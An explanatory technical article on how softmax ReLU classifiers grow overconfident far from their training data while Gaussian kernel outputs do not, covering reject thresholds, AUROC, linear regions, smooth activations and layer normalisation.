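# Softmax ReLU classifiers and radial basis outputs far from the training data

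## Confidence, thresholds and rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of medical measurements, and returns one class from a fixed list. Neural networks learn such functions from labelled examples, called the training data. Because the list is fixed, a network trained to sort handwritten digits returns a digit even when given a photograph of a shoe. The photograph is an unfamiliar input, which much of the literature calls "out-of-distribution" because it comes from outside the distribution that the training data came from.

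Most classifiers produce a score for their answer, and using the answer only when the score is high is a good safeguard only if the score drops on inputs unlike the training data. Whether it drops depends a lot on the design of the last layer. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the standard design, a softmax output on a ReLU network, becomes arbitrarily confident along almost every direction away from the data. An older design, the radial basis or Gaussian kernel output, scores an input by its distance from stored centres, and its confidence falls as that distance grows.

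### From input to score

The network can be split into two parts. The feature map φ turns the input x, a list of numbers, into a list of features z = φ(x), and the output layer turns those features into one score per class. In a network for photographs, the feature map contains nearly all the layers.

Many feature maps consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit takes a weighted sum t of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs max(0, t). For example, a unit that computes max(0, 2x − 6) stays at 0 until x reaches 3 and then climbs with slope 2, so its graph is two straight pieces that meet at x = 3. Networks of such units are also piecewise linear. Hein and colleagues describe how the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided pieces, called linear regions, on each of which the network is a single affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant).

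The standard output layer gives each class k a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ, and computes a raw score called a logit:

fₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ

Softmax then turns the logits into numbers that are positive and sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Softmax confidence is the largest class probability in the softmax output. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the confidence is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. Adding 100 to all three logits leaves it at 0.67, because only the gaps between logits matter. Doubling the logits widens the gaps and raises the confidence to 0.87, and multiplying them by ten raises it above 0.9999. With K classes, the confidence cannot fall below 1/K.

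A kernel output replaces the logits with distances. Each class has a centroid cₖ, a point in feature space that stands for the class, and its score is

sₖ = exp(−‖z − cₖ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖z − cₖ‖ is the distance from the features to the centroid. The score is 1 at the centroid. The length scale σ sets how quickly it falls: with σ = 1 the score is 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.01 at distance 3, while with σ = 2 it is still 0.61 at distance 2. Variants differ in detail. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) multiply the features by a separate matrix for each class before measuring the distance, and average the squared distance over the centroid's coordinates. Since the scores need not sum to 1, all of them can be close to 0 at once, which amounts to "none of these classes". Softmax has no such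 output. Some classifiers feed kernel scores into a softmax as if they were logits, and those get the 1/K floor back.

### Answering or passing the input on

A threshold rule uses the classifier's answer if its confidence is at least a fixed number τ, and otherwise withholds the answer and passes the input to a person or another system. With τ = 0.8, the example with logits 2, 1 and 0 goes to the person. Hein and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who checks the diagnosis and a car that falls back on redundant sensors. For reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by acting and collecting rewards, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, mention handing control back to a safe controller. Agents also face a difficulty that photo classifiers don't, because each action helps determine the next input.

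*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), traces the idea of letting a model decline to make a prediction back to at least 1970. It describes such a system as a predictor paired with a rejector. The rejector may examine the input alone, use the predictor's output, or be combined with the predictor in one model. A confidence threshold is a rejector that uses the predictor's output. It takes almost no work to add to an existing classifier, but it can be no better than the confidence score it uses.

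A single confidence threshold is not always the best rule, even with a decent score. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) recounts a 2016 argument that thresholding confidence is generally suboptimal unless the predictor is the Bayes classifier, which always picks the truly most probable class. The proposed alternative is to learn the rejector together with the predictor. Thresholds are still used, and *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) works out where to set a pair of them when people oversee the doubtful cases.

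### Which inputs get through

The acceptance region is the set of inputs whose confidence reaches the threshold. It is bounded if some ball of finite radius contains all of it, and unbounded if it has members arbitrarily far away. For a kernel output the shape follows from the formula. The score reaches τ exactly when

‖z − cₖ‖ ≤ σ √(2 ln(1/τ))

which is a ball around the centroid. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5 its radius is 1.18, and lowering τ to 0.1 widens it to 2.15. Several classes give several balls, still a bounded set. For softmax with two classes, confidence reaches 0.9 exactly when one logit exceeds the other by ln 9, about 2.2. The logits are affine in the features, so for each class the accepted set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and it runs on forever.

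In *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?*, Gori and Scarselli (1998) distinguished open separation surfaces from closed (bounded) ones. They studied networks of sigmoidal units, whose output levels off at both ends, unlike a ReLU's. Such networks always have open surfaces when they have no more hidden units than inputs. With more hidden units the surfaces can close, but deciding whether a given network's surfaces do is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. They concluded that these networks are unsuited to tasks that need reliable rejection. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) describes how a threshold limits the accepted region if the score decreases away from the training data.

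However, both formulas above describe regions in feature space, and a region that is bounded there can be unbounded in input space. Suppose the input has two coordinates and the feature map keeps only the first, φ(x₁, x₂) = x₁. A kernel centred at 0 with σ = 1 and τ = 0.5 accepts features between −1.18 and 1.18. The accepted inputs form a vertical strip of infinite height, because x₂ can be anything. The same caution applies when *Towards Open World Recognition* extends its result to scores computed after a linear projection. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) states this limit explicitly for OpenMax, its replacement for softmax, which controls the risk of accepting unknown inputs "as measured in the AV feature space", the space of the network's activation vectors. Learned feature maps can also send clearly different inputs to nearly the same features, which is harder to see than in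 the projection example and which researchers call feature collapse.

An acceptance region can also be unbounded in feature space but bounded in input space. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, each between 0 and 1, is a point in a 784-dimensional cube whose farthest corners are only 28 apart. Any acceptance region inside that cube is bounded, even if a softmax classifier accepts an infinite half-space of features. A kernel placed on raw pixels rejects none of these images if its ball has a radius above 28. Boundedness alone is therefore a weak guarantee for images, because the size of the region and what falls inside it also matter.

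"Far from the training data" has two senses. In Hein and colleagues' theorem, it means distance, with inputs scaled up without limit. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) use it for unfamiliar image datasets whose pixels stay in the normal range, and note that out-of-range pixels are trivial to detect. A classifier can do well on one kind of input and badly on the other.

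### AUROC and the missing threshold

To test a rejection score, researchers take familiar inputs that the classifier did not train on, add a set of unfamiliar ones, and measure how well the score separates the two. They usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more certain than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Softmax confidence did reasonably well on the image benchmarks of 2021, when Pearce and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99, depending on datasets and architectures. They found that methods built specifically to capture uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05.

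AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, but a threshold of 0.6 that used to work would then reject everything. An AUROC of 1 guarantees that some threshold separates the two test sets perfectly, but it doesn't give the threshold's value, which a deployed system needs before unfamiliar inputs arrive.

People commonly set the threshold using only familiar inputs, so that 95% of them pass. The share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass is called the false positive rate at 95% true positives, where "positive" means familiar, as in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN method. The resulting threshold can be surprisingly low. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) found a threshold of 0.38 softmax confidence for two classifiers of the 1,000 ImageNet photo categories.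 This method also sends one in twenty familiar inputs to a person unnecessarily.

In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) show how far apart the two measures can be. They applied ODIN, which builds its score from softmax confidence, to a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and tested it on three sets of unfamiliar images. They used two thresholds. One accepted 95% of the familiar images. The other, tuned on a fourth set of unfamiliar images, rejected 19.6% of the familiar ones. They count unfamiliar inputs as positives, so their false negatives are the unfamiliar images described here as accepted.

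| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Accepted, with 5% of familiar images rejected | Accepted, with 19.6% of familiar images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (assorted objects) | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.899 | 50.9% | 17.0% |

With an AUROC of 0.899, half the house numbers still passed the conventional threshold. The stricter threshold cut that to 17% but rejected four times as many familiar images. AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so it can't show which is better. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the time a person would spend checking rejected images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues add that testers often pick a new threshold for each set of unfamiliar images, which nobody can do in deployment.

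Some test sets of unfamiliar inputs for ImageNet classifiers contain objects from ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of several such sets and found these objects in 59.5% of the sample from Places. A classifier that recognised the object and answered confidently was penalised. On some sets, removing these images cut the measured false positive rate by more than half, so rates published before the clean-up probably overstate the failures.

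### Unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs

Low confidence has two different causes. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous because it fits either digit, even if the classifier was trained on many examples of both. A picture of clothing given to the same classifier is unfamiliar. Pearce and colleagues use these examples to distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from unfamiliarity. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe aleatoric uncertainty as several possible answers and epistemic uncertainty as several possible models that all fit the data. More data of the right kind reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

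A threshold on the highest class score cannot separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. If two centroids are 4 apart and σ = 1, a point midway between them is at distance 2 from both, and each class scores it 0.14. A point on the outer side of the first centroid, at distance 2 from it and 6 from the second, also has a highest score of 0.14. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to kernel outputs in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*: an ambiguous input looks far from every centroid and so is mistaken for an unfamiliar one. A network can avoid this by placing the centroids of easily confused classes close together, as van Amersfoort and colleagues showed on two overlapping clouds of points, though they conceded that they had no formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

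Mukhoti and colleagues mixed deliberately ambiguous digits into a standard digit dataset and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes, was consistently high for the ambiguous digits. For the clothing it could be anywhere from low to high, and it could differ between networks trained on the same data. A rule that rejects both kinds of input may be good enough if the only aim is to withhold doubtful answers. But whoever reviews the rejected inputs has to handle the two kinds differently, because an ambiguous digit needs a second look and a picture of clothing belongs to none of the classes.

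For each of the six cases below, the question is whether an input unlike the training data falls outside the acceptance region or the feature map places it inside. The first case is a ReLU classifier with softmax output, evaluated on inputs increasingly far from its training data. The second places Gaussian kernels directly on the inputs, and the third uses a kernel output on learned features that accepts far-away inputs. The fourth trains class centroids with a gradient penalty, which discourages the scores from ignoring changes in the input. The fifth uses Gaussian-process outputs, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features, on constrained and unconstrained feature maps. The sixth covers methods that limit far-away confidence without class centroids.

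## A ReLU classifier with softmax output, followed away from its data

As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx moves along a ray away from the origin and eventually far from any finite set of training data. Hein and colleagues prove that confidence tends to 1 along almost every such ray. Their proof uses only the fact that the network is piecewise linear, so the result holds whatever the training data were and however well the training went.

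### Linear regions

A ReLU is on when its weighted sum is positive and off when it outputs 0. Once it is known which units are on for a given input, each layer is just a matrix multiplication plus a constant, with zeros in the places of the units that are off. Multiplying the layers out leaves one affine function:

f(x) = Vx + a

V has one row per class and one column per input coordinate, and the vector a has one constant per class. The logit of class k is therefore vₖ · x + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. Inputs that activate the same units have the same V and a.

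A linear region is the set of inputs that share an on/off pattern. Inside it, each hidden unit's weighted sum is an affine function of the input, so requiring the unit to be on (or off) confines the input to one side of a flat boundary. The region is the overlap of these half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. It is therefore convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The number of regions is finite because N units have at most 2^N on/off patterns. The proof needs both facts.

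Convolutions, skip connections and average pooling are linear, so a network that uses them is still affine on each of finitely many convex pieces. The same holds with max pooling and with leaky ReLUs, which pass negative values on at a reduced slope. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, is also affine at test time, because it rescales activations by statistics that stay fixed after training.

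### The ray settles in one region

For any input x, there are a factor α > 0 and a linear region Q such that βx lies in Q for every β ≥ α (Lemma 3.1 in the paper).

Each region is convex, so it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a region therefore cannot return to it, and the part of the ray inside each region is a single unbroken stretch. The regions cover the whole input space and there are finitely many of them, so finitely many stretches cover the whole ray. Since the ray is infinitely long, one of these stretches must be infinitely long too, and its region is Q.

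The same argument works for a ray x₀ + βu that starts at any input x₀, not only the origin, and goes in any direction u. This will matter below for inputs in which only one measurement is wrong.

### Confidence tends to 1

Theorem 3.1 assumes only that V has no two identical rows in any region. Then for almost any input x and any ε > 0, there are a factor α and a class k such that the network's confidence in k at αx is at least 1 − ε. This confidence tends to 1 as α goes to infinity.

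By the lemma, the ray is inside a single region from some point on, and there the network is one affine function with fixed V and a. Let k be the class with the largest value of vₖ · x, which is the class whose logit climbs fastest along the ray. The gap between its logit and that of another class j is

fₖ(αx) − fⱼ(αx) = α (vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

The constants aₖ − aⱼ don't change with α, while the first term grows in proportion to it, since (vₖ − vⱼ) · x is positive. Every gap thus grows linearly without limit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(fₖ) gives

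pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gapⱼ))

where the sum runs over the other classes. Each exponential shrinks to 0, so pₖ tends to 1.

With ten classes, a gap of 9.2 between the largest logit and each of the others is enough for 99.9% confidence. If the smallest gap grows by 1 for each unit of α and the constants are negligible, the network reaches that confidence by α = 9.2. If the gap grows by 0.01, it takes α = 920. The theorem guarantees that the network eventually reaches this confidence, but it doesn't specify how large α must be.

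The argument holds whether or not the input resembles class k. The slopes in the outermost regions come from whatever weights fitted the training data, and the network extends them indefinitely. The same paper contains the opposite result for Gaussian kernels placed directly on the inputs, where the gaps shrink with distance.

### A network with two inputs

The smallest example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes with logits

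f₁ = max(0, x₁) and f₂ = max(0, −x₁)

The classifier has two linear regions, the half-planes to the right and left of the vertical axis. The rows of V are (1, 0) and (0, 0) on the right, and (0, 0) and (−1, 0) on the left. The gap between the logits is |x₁|, so the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−|x₁|)).

Suppose the training inputs of the two classes lie close to (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The network's confidence is 0.881 at (2, 0) and 0.99995 at (10, 0). A threshold low enough to accept a typical training input, such as 0.85, also accepts (10, 0) and (1,000,000, 0), and the network assigns both of them higher confidence than any training input. The threshold also accepts (2, 1000), with confidence 0.881, because the logits do not depend on x₂.

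Along the x₂ axis both logits are 0, so the confidence stays at 0.5 at any distance. This is one of the directions that "almost any" excludes. In general, two classes tie for the steepest slope only if (vₖ − vⱼ) · x = 0, and the inputs that satisfy this equation form a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the input space. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so the slices together have zero volume, and a random direction has probability 0 of falling on one. Directions close to a slice are common, though, and the confidence climbs slowly along them. On a ray one degree from the x₂ axis, x₁ reaches 10 only at a distance of 573.

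### Identical rows

A region in which V has identical rows is a different kind of exception, because it can fill a large part of the input space. If the second logit in the example becomes max(0, x₁ − 1), both logits increase with slope 1 to the right of x₁ = 1, so the gap stays at 1 and the confidence at 0.731 over that whole half-plane. To the left of the vertical axis, both units are off and the confidence is 0.5.

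The condition is somewhat stronger than the proof requires. Only the steepest row has to be unique, so identical rows don't matter if they belong to other classes. Hein and colleagues considered the condition very weak and wrote that its failure is "hardly imaginable" for a normally trained network, unless the output is constant. They also saw no way to enforce such a failure during training.

This exception does occur in trained networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, followed the confidence of several classifiers along 100 outward paths. One of them was trained with GOOD, a method that computes an upper bound on the confidence around unfamiliar training images and trains the network to lower it. Its confidence stayed low far from the data because all the units in its last hidden layer had switched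 off, which makes the logits constant and every row of V zero. GOOD does not guarantee that this happens in every direction, and Meinke and colleagues concluded that a reliable fix has to change the architecture.

### Temperature

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. A T above 1 narrows the gaps between them and lowers the confidence, and the ODIN method uses it to reject unfamiliar inputs. In the two-input network, a temperature of 10 changes the confidence to 1 / (1 + exp(−|x₁| / 10)), so each confidence value occurs ten times further out. The value 0.881 moves from (2, 0) to (20, 0), and 0.99995 moves from (10, 0) to (100, 0).

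Dividing the logits of a ReLU network by a temperature T divides both their slopes and their constants by T. The class with the largest slope stays the same, the gaps between its logit and the others still grow without limit, and the confidence still tends to 1. Hein and colleagues add that ODIN's other step, a small change to the input in the direction of increasing confidence, cannot help either. With two classes, temperature doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. A rejection threshold τ below 1 also fails, because the confidence along almost every ray eventually rises above τ and stays there.

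### Scaling noise images until the network is sure

The theorem would matter little if confidence became high only at factors in the billions, so Hein and colleagues measured how far from the data it becomes high in trained networks. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and residual networks for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The results below are for plain networks, which were trained only on images from their own dataset. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that already reduces overconfidence.

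For each network, they filled an image with uniform random noise and multiplied it by α, starting from 1, to find the smallest α at which the confidence reached 99.9%. They took the median α over 10,000 such images. Scaled images usually have pixels brighter than the maximum of 1, so they also projected each one back to the range of valid images and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%.

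| Dataset | Test error | Median α for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The scaling factors are small. A uniform noise image of 784 pixels lies at a distance of about 16 from the all-black image. Scaling it by 1.5 increases that distance to 24, still less than the 28 between the all-black and all-white images. Training on noise images, the last of the six cases, raised most of these factors, but Hein and colleagues could still reach 99.9% confidence by scaling far enough.

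Projection sets every pixel above 1 back to 1. At α = 1.5 this affects about a third of the pixels, and the result still looks like noise. At α = 28.1 it affects over 96% of them, and the result is nearly white. The projected images are valid, so a check for out-of-range pixels would not flag them. A check on average brightness would probably flag the nearly white ones.

### What the theorem leaves open for images

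Hein and colleagues state that Theorem 3.1 does not directly apply to images, because it needs an unbounded input space and images lie in a bounded box. The projection results show that plain networks can be overconfident inside the box too, but these results are measurements on noise and don't follow from the theorem.

The same digit classifier did much better on photographs. It gave greyscale CIFAR-10 images a mean confidence of 0.49, against 0.99 for digits, and its confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.996. A network can therefore reject photographs almost perfectly while still accepting nearly all scaled noise.

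There is also evidence that confidence falls as images become less familiar. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) discusses a finding by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets with shifted inputs, for both convolutional networks and Transformers. Kang and colleagues found that as high-dimensional inputs became less familiar, predictions moved towards a constant close to the one with the lowest average loss on the training data. For a softmax classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, that constant gives each class its frequency in the training data. With ten equally common classes, each gets a probability of 0.1, the lowest confidence possible.

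The two findings are compatible because they concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues scale an input up without limit, and the activations grow with it. Rocha and colleagues explain the drift by proposing that unfamiliar inputs lead to features from which the network outputs little more than its constant terms. For a photo classifier, the drift is probably the better guide to ordinary unfamiliar images, while the theorem is probably more useful for understanding what can happen when activations become unusually large.

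### Tables of measurements

Many other inputs have no fixed bounds. A hospital record can contain a value a thousand times too large because someone entered it in the wrong unit, while the rest of the record is normal. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this situation by scaling one input feature and keeping the others fixed. The record then moves along a ray that starts at a familiar input, and it too eventually stays in one linear region.

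They proved that the classifier's uncertainty converges to a fixed level if V has no zero entries in the regions concerned. If one class has the steepest slope in the scaled feature, the classifier approaches complete certainty. The proof covers entropy and other common measures of uncertainty. It also covers ensembles (several networks trained separately) and variational methods, which draw many versions of one network from a learned distribution over its weights.

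They concluded that such classifiers cannot reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. That is fair if "reliably" means that uncertainty should keep rising with distance, but uncertainty that levels off can still be high. Suppose three of five networks in an ensemble become certain of one class and the other two of another. The averaged confidence then settles at 0.6, and a threshold of 0.8 rejects the input however far out it lies. If all five agree, the same threshold accepts it, so the outcome depends on whether the outer slopes of separately trained networks differ.

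### GELU and other smooth activations

Many current networks have no ReLUs. Among the image networks in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), ResNet101 is piecewise linear, ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU activations, and EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU, also called Swish. MobileNetV4 mixes ReLU stages with smooth ones. GELU multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and SiLU multiplies t by 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Both curve smoothly near 0 and approach ReLU, max(0, t), far from it.

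Lemma 3.1 does not hold as stated for a smooth network, which has no linear regions, but a limiting version does. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that a ReLU network approaches an affine function along every ray, and they noted that the proof also applies to activations that converge to ReLU, including Swish. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, showed that GELU scales like ReLU for large inputs. The last step of Hein and colleagues' proof therefore still works. If one class's logit has a larger limiting slope than all the others, the gaps between it and the other logits grow linearly and the confidence tends to 1.

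In the two-input network, replacing ReLU with GELU or SiLU leaves the confidence unchanged at every point. With GELU, f₁ − f₂ is x₁ times the sum of two probabilities. These add up to 1, so the difference is still x₁. The same is true of SiLU.

Rocha and colleagues warn against judging from a single unit whether the ReLU result extends to GELU networks. They trained small single-input GELU networks to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, and in 14 of 15 runs the output grew without limit on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out to 0 in the other. A trained network normally contains units with positive and with negative input weights, and each group makes the output grow on its own side. In the remaining run all the input weights were positive, and the output levelled off on the left.

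These were regression networks with one input, and Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about divergence to regression outputs without normalisation. The logits of an unnormalised classifier have the same form. Softmax hides their growth, however, by turning a diverging logit gap into a confident prediction, whereas a diverging regression output soon looks absurd.

Activations that level off on both sides behave differently. Ziyin and colleagues proved that a network of tanh units, which level off at −1 and 1, tends to a constant along every ray. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, added that the approach is exponentially fast for tanh and sigmoid networks with one input and one output. The logits of such a network are bounded, so its confidence has a ceiling below 1. But the ceiling can be very close to 1, and far along a ray the confidence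 stays near its limit instead of falling. If that limit is above the threshold, the acceptance region is unbounded, which fits Gori and Scarselli's finding that sigmoidal networks often have open separation surfaces.

### Layer normalisation before the output

Layer normalisation, which is standard in Transformers, subtracts the mean of a layer's values for one input and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting vector of n features always has length √n, however large the input was. If the output layer follows directly, the gap between two logits is at most √n times the length of wₖ − wⱼ, plus the difference between the constants. The logits are therefore bounded, so Theorem 3.1 no longer applies.

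The bound still allows very high confidence. With 768 features, √n is about 27.7. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can reach 27.7, which in a two-class classifier gives a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻¹². Whether the feature map produces features that reach the bound depends on training.

The two-input network shows the effect of each design. The rows marked "×5" use logits multiplied by 5, as larger output weights would produce.

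| Design | Confidence at (2, 0) | At (10, 0) | At (1000, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, GELU or SiLU | 0.881 | 0.99995 | above 0.99999 |
| tanh | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| tanh, ×5 | 0.99993 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |
| ReLU, then layer normalisation | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| ReLU, then layer normalisation, ×5 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |

With layer normalisation, the features at any point to the right of the axis become (1, −1), so the gap is 2 whether x₁ is 0.01 or a million. The far-away input therefore scores the same as the training data. This is an improvement on the plain ReLU network, where it scores higher, but no threshold can accept (2, 0) and reject (1000, 0).

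Ziomek and colleagues studied layer normalisation in infinitely wide regression networks trained to convergence. Without it, some training sets lead to expected outputs that grow without bound. A single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network gives the expected output a finite bound for every training set. Their experiments on ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units agreed with the theory. Beyond the training data, the plain networks' output continued in a straight line, while the normalised networks' output soon levelled off, wherever the normalisation was placed.

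They did not study softmax confidence, and a bound on the logits keeps confidence away from 1 only if the bound is small. They also proved that low training loss alone does not guarantee such a bound. Weights that fit the training data equally well can give a network with layer normalisation arbitrarily large outputs, so the guarantee depends on which of those weights gradient descent reaches.

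## Gaussian kernels placed directly on the inputs

Radial basis function (RBF) networks were popular in the 1990s. Each unit is a kernel with its own centre in input space, and each class's logit is a weighted sum of the kernel values. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Khanna, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes how designers usually found the centres by clustering the training data, set each width from the distances within the cluster, and then fitted the weights by linear or logistic regression.

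Every kernel decays to 0 with distance, so the logits do too. The gaps between logits therefore shrink, whereas in a ReLU network they grow without limit. Hein and colleagues proved this as a theorem with an explicit distance. They regarded the effect as qualitatively known but could find no earlier reference for it.

### A distance that depends on the weights

Place one kernel on each training input x₁, …, x_N. The logit of class k is

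fₖ(x) = Σₗ wₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where wₖₗ is the weight of kernel l for class k. The constant γ equals 1/2σ², so a large γ means a short length scale. The theorem needs two more quantities. One is r, the distance from x to the nearest training input. The other is A, which measures how much the weights of two classes differ: for each pair of classes j and k, add up |wⱼₗ − wₖₗ| over all the kernels, and let A be the largest of these sums.

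Theorem 3.2 states that if ε > 0 and

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln( A / ln(1 + Kε) )

then the softmax probability of every class lies between 1/K − ε and 1/K + ε.

The proof starts from the gap between two logits:

fⱼ(x) − fₖ(x) = Σₗ (wⱼₗ − wₖₗ) exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Every training input is at least r away from x, so no kernel value exceeds exp(−γr²). The absolute value of the gap is therefore at most A exp(−γr²), which is at most ln(1 + Kε) by the condition on r.

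The same rearrangement of the softmax formula as in the ReLU proof gives

pₖ = 1 / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ − fₖ)

where the sum runs over all K classes, including k itself. Each exponential lies between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε, so

1 / (K(1 + Kε)) ≤ pₖ ≤ (1 + Kε) / K

The right-hand side equals 1/K + ε. Since (1 − Kε)(1 + Kε) = 1 − K²ε² is at most 1, the left-hand side is at least (1 − Kε)/K = 1/K − ε, which completes the proof.

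The theorem is stated for a network trained with cross-entropy loss, but the proof doesn't use this. Training affects the result only through A, which can be computed from the weights. The centres don't have to be training inputs either, as long as r is the distance to the nearest centre.

For ten classes, γ = 1, A = 20 and ε = 0.01, the inner logarithm is ln 1.1 ≈ 0.0953, and the distance is √(ln(20 / 0.0953)) ≈ 2.31. An input more than 2.31 from every training input therefore gets a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 for each class. With γ = 0.01, the length scale is ten times longer, so the distance is 23.1.

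The distance depends much less on the weights. With γ = 1, raising A from 20 to 20,000 increases it only from 2.31 to 3.50, because the distance depends on A through the square root of a logarithm. With A kept at 20, tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.001 increases it from 2.31 to 2.76.

The theorem also limits the acceptance region for any threshold above 1/K. For a threshold of 0.8 with ten classes, setting ε = 0.7 gives a distance of 1.50 when γ = 1 and A = 20, so every accepted input lies within 1.50 of a training input.

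### Constant terms and stacked layers

The logits in the theorem have no constant term, and the result depends on this. Consider two classes, one input and a single kernel at 0, with

f₁ = 10 exp(−x²/2) and f₂ = 5

At x = 0 the classifier picks class 1 with confidence 0.993. Far from the training data, f₁ is practically 0 while f₂ is still 5, so the classifier picks class 2 with confidence 0.993, however large the distance. This solution fits the training data well and needs no kernels for class 2. In general, the confidence of a kernel network with constants levels out at the largest softmax probability of those constants, which can be anywhere between 1/K and 1.

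Khanna and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they stacked several kernel layers. Training left one class without any centres near it, so the early layers mapped that class to a vector of zeros, and a later layer placed a centre at zero to recognise it. Inputs far from all the data also map to zeros, so the network assigned them to that class with high confidence. They saw this on a toy dataset of four crescent-shaped classes.

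Their remedy multiplies the kernel values in each layer by a factor that drops towards 0 once an input has been far from every centre in an earlier layer. This failed on its own because training produced at least one very wide kernel per layer, whose value stayed near 1 even at large distances. They then scaled each kernel so that widening it lowered its peak. Trainable widths can cause the same problem for Theorem 3.2. The proof still works when each kernel has its own γ, but the smallest γ determines how far an input must be for the guarantee to hold, so one very wide kernel can make that distance too large to be useful.

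### Levelling out at 1/K or falling to 0

The network of Theorem 3.2 applies a softmax to kernel sums, so its confidence far from the training data approaches 1/K, the lowest a softmax allows. If each class instead has a separate kernel score sₖ, all the scores approach 0.

Khanna and colleagues attribute the 1/K floor to both the softmax and the training loss. Cross-entropy assumes that every input belongs to one of the K classes. The researchers replaced it with a separate yes-or-no problem, with its own loss, for each class, so that a network can learn to output "no" for all of them.

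The two designs also differ in what a low score means. With two classes, softmax gives a confidence of 0.5 both to an input between them and to an input far from both. With ten classes, softmax distinguishes these cases better, because an input between two classes gets roughly 0.5 for each, while a far-away input gets 0.1 for every class. Separate Gaussian scores for each class can distinguish the two cases if the centres are close together. With centres 2 apart and σ = 1, the midpoint scores 0.61 for both classes, and a distant point scores almost 0 for both.

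*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) treats lack of data and ambiguity as separate grounds for rejection, and compares two networks trained on a two-dimensional toy dataset with three classes. The softmax network was highly confident in regions that contained no data, so a threshold on its confidence could not reject them. The network with a kernel output assigned points in those regions large distances from every class, and a threshold on distance rejected most of the empty space with little loss of accuracy. The difference is easy to see in a plot, but such a small example gives little evidence about larger problems.

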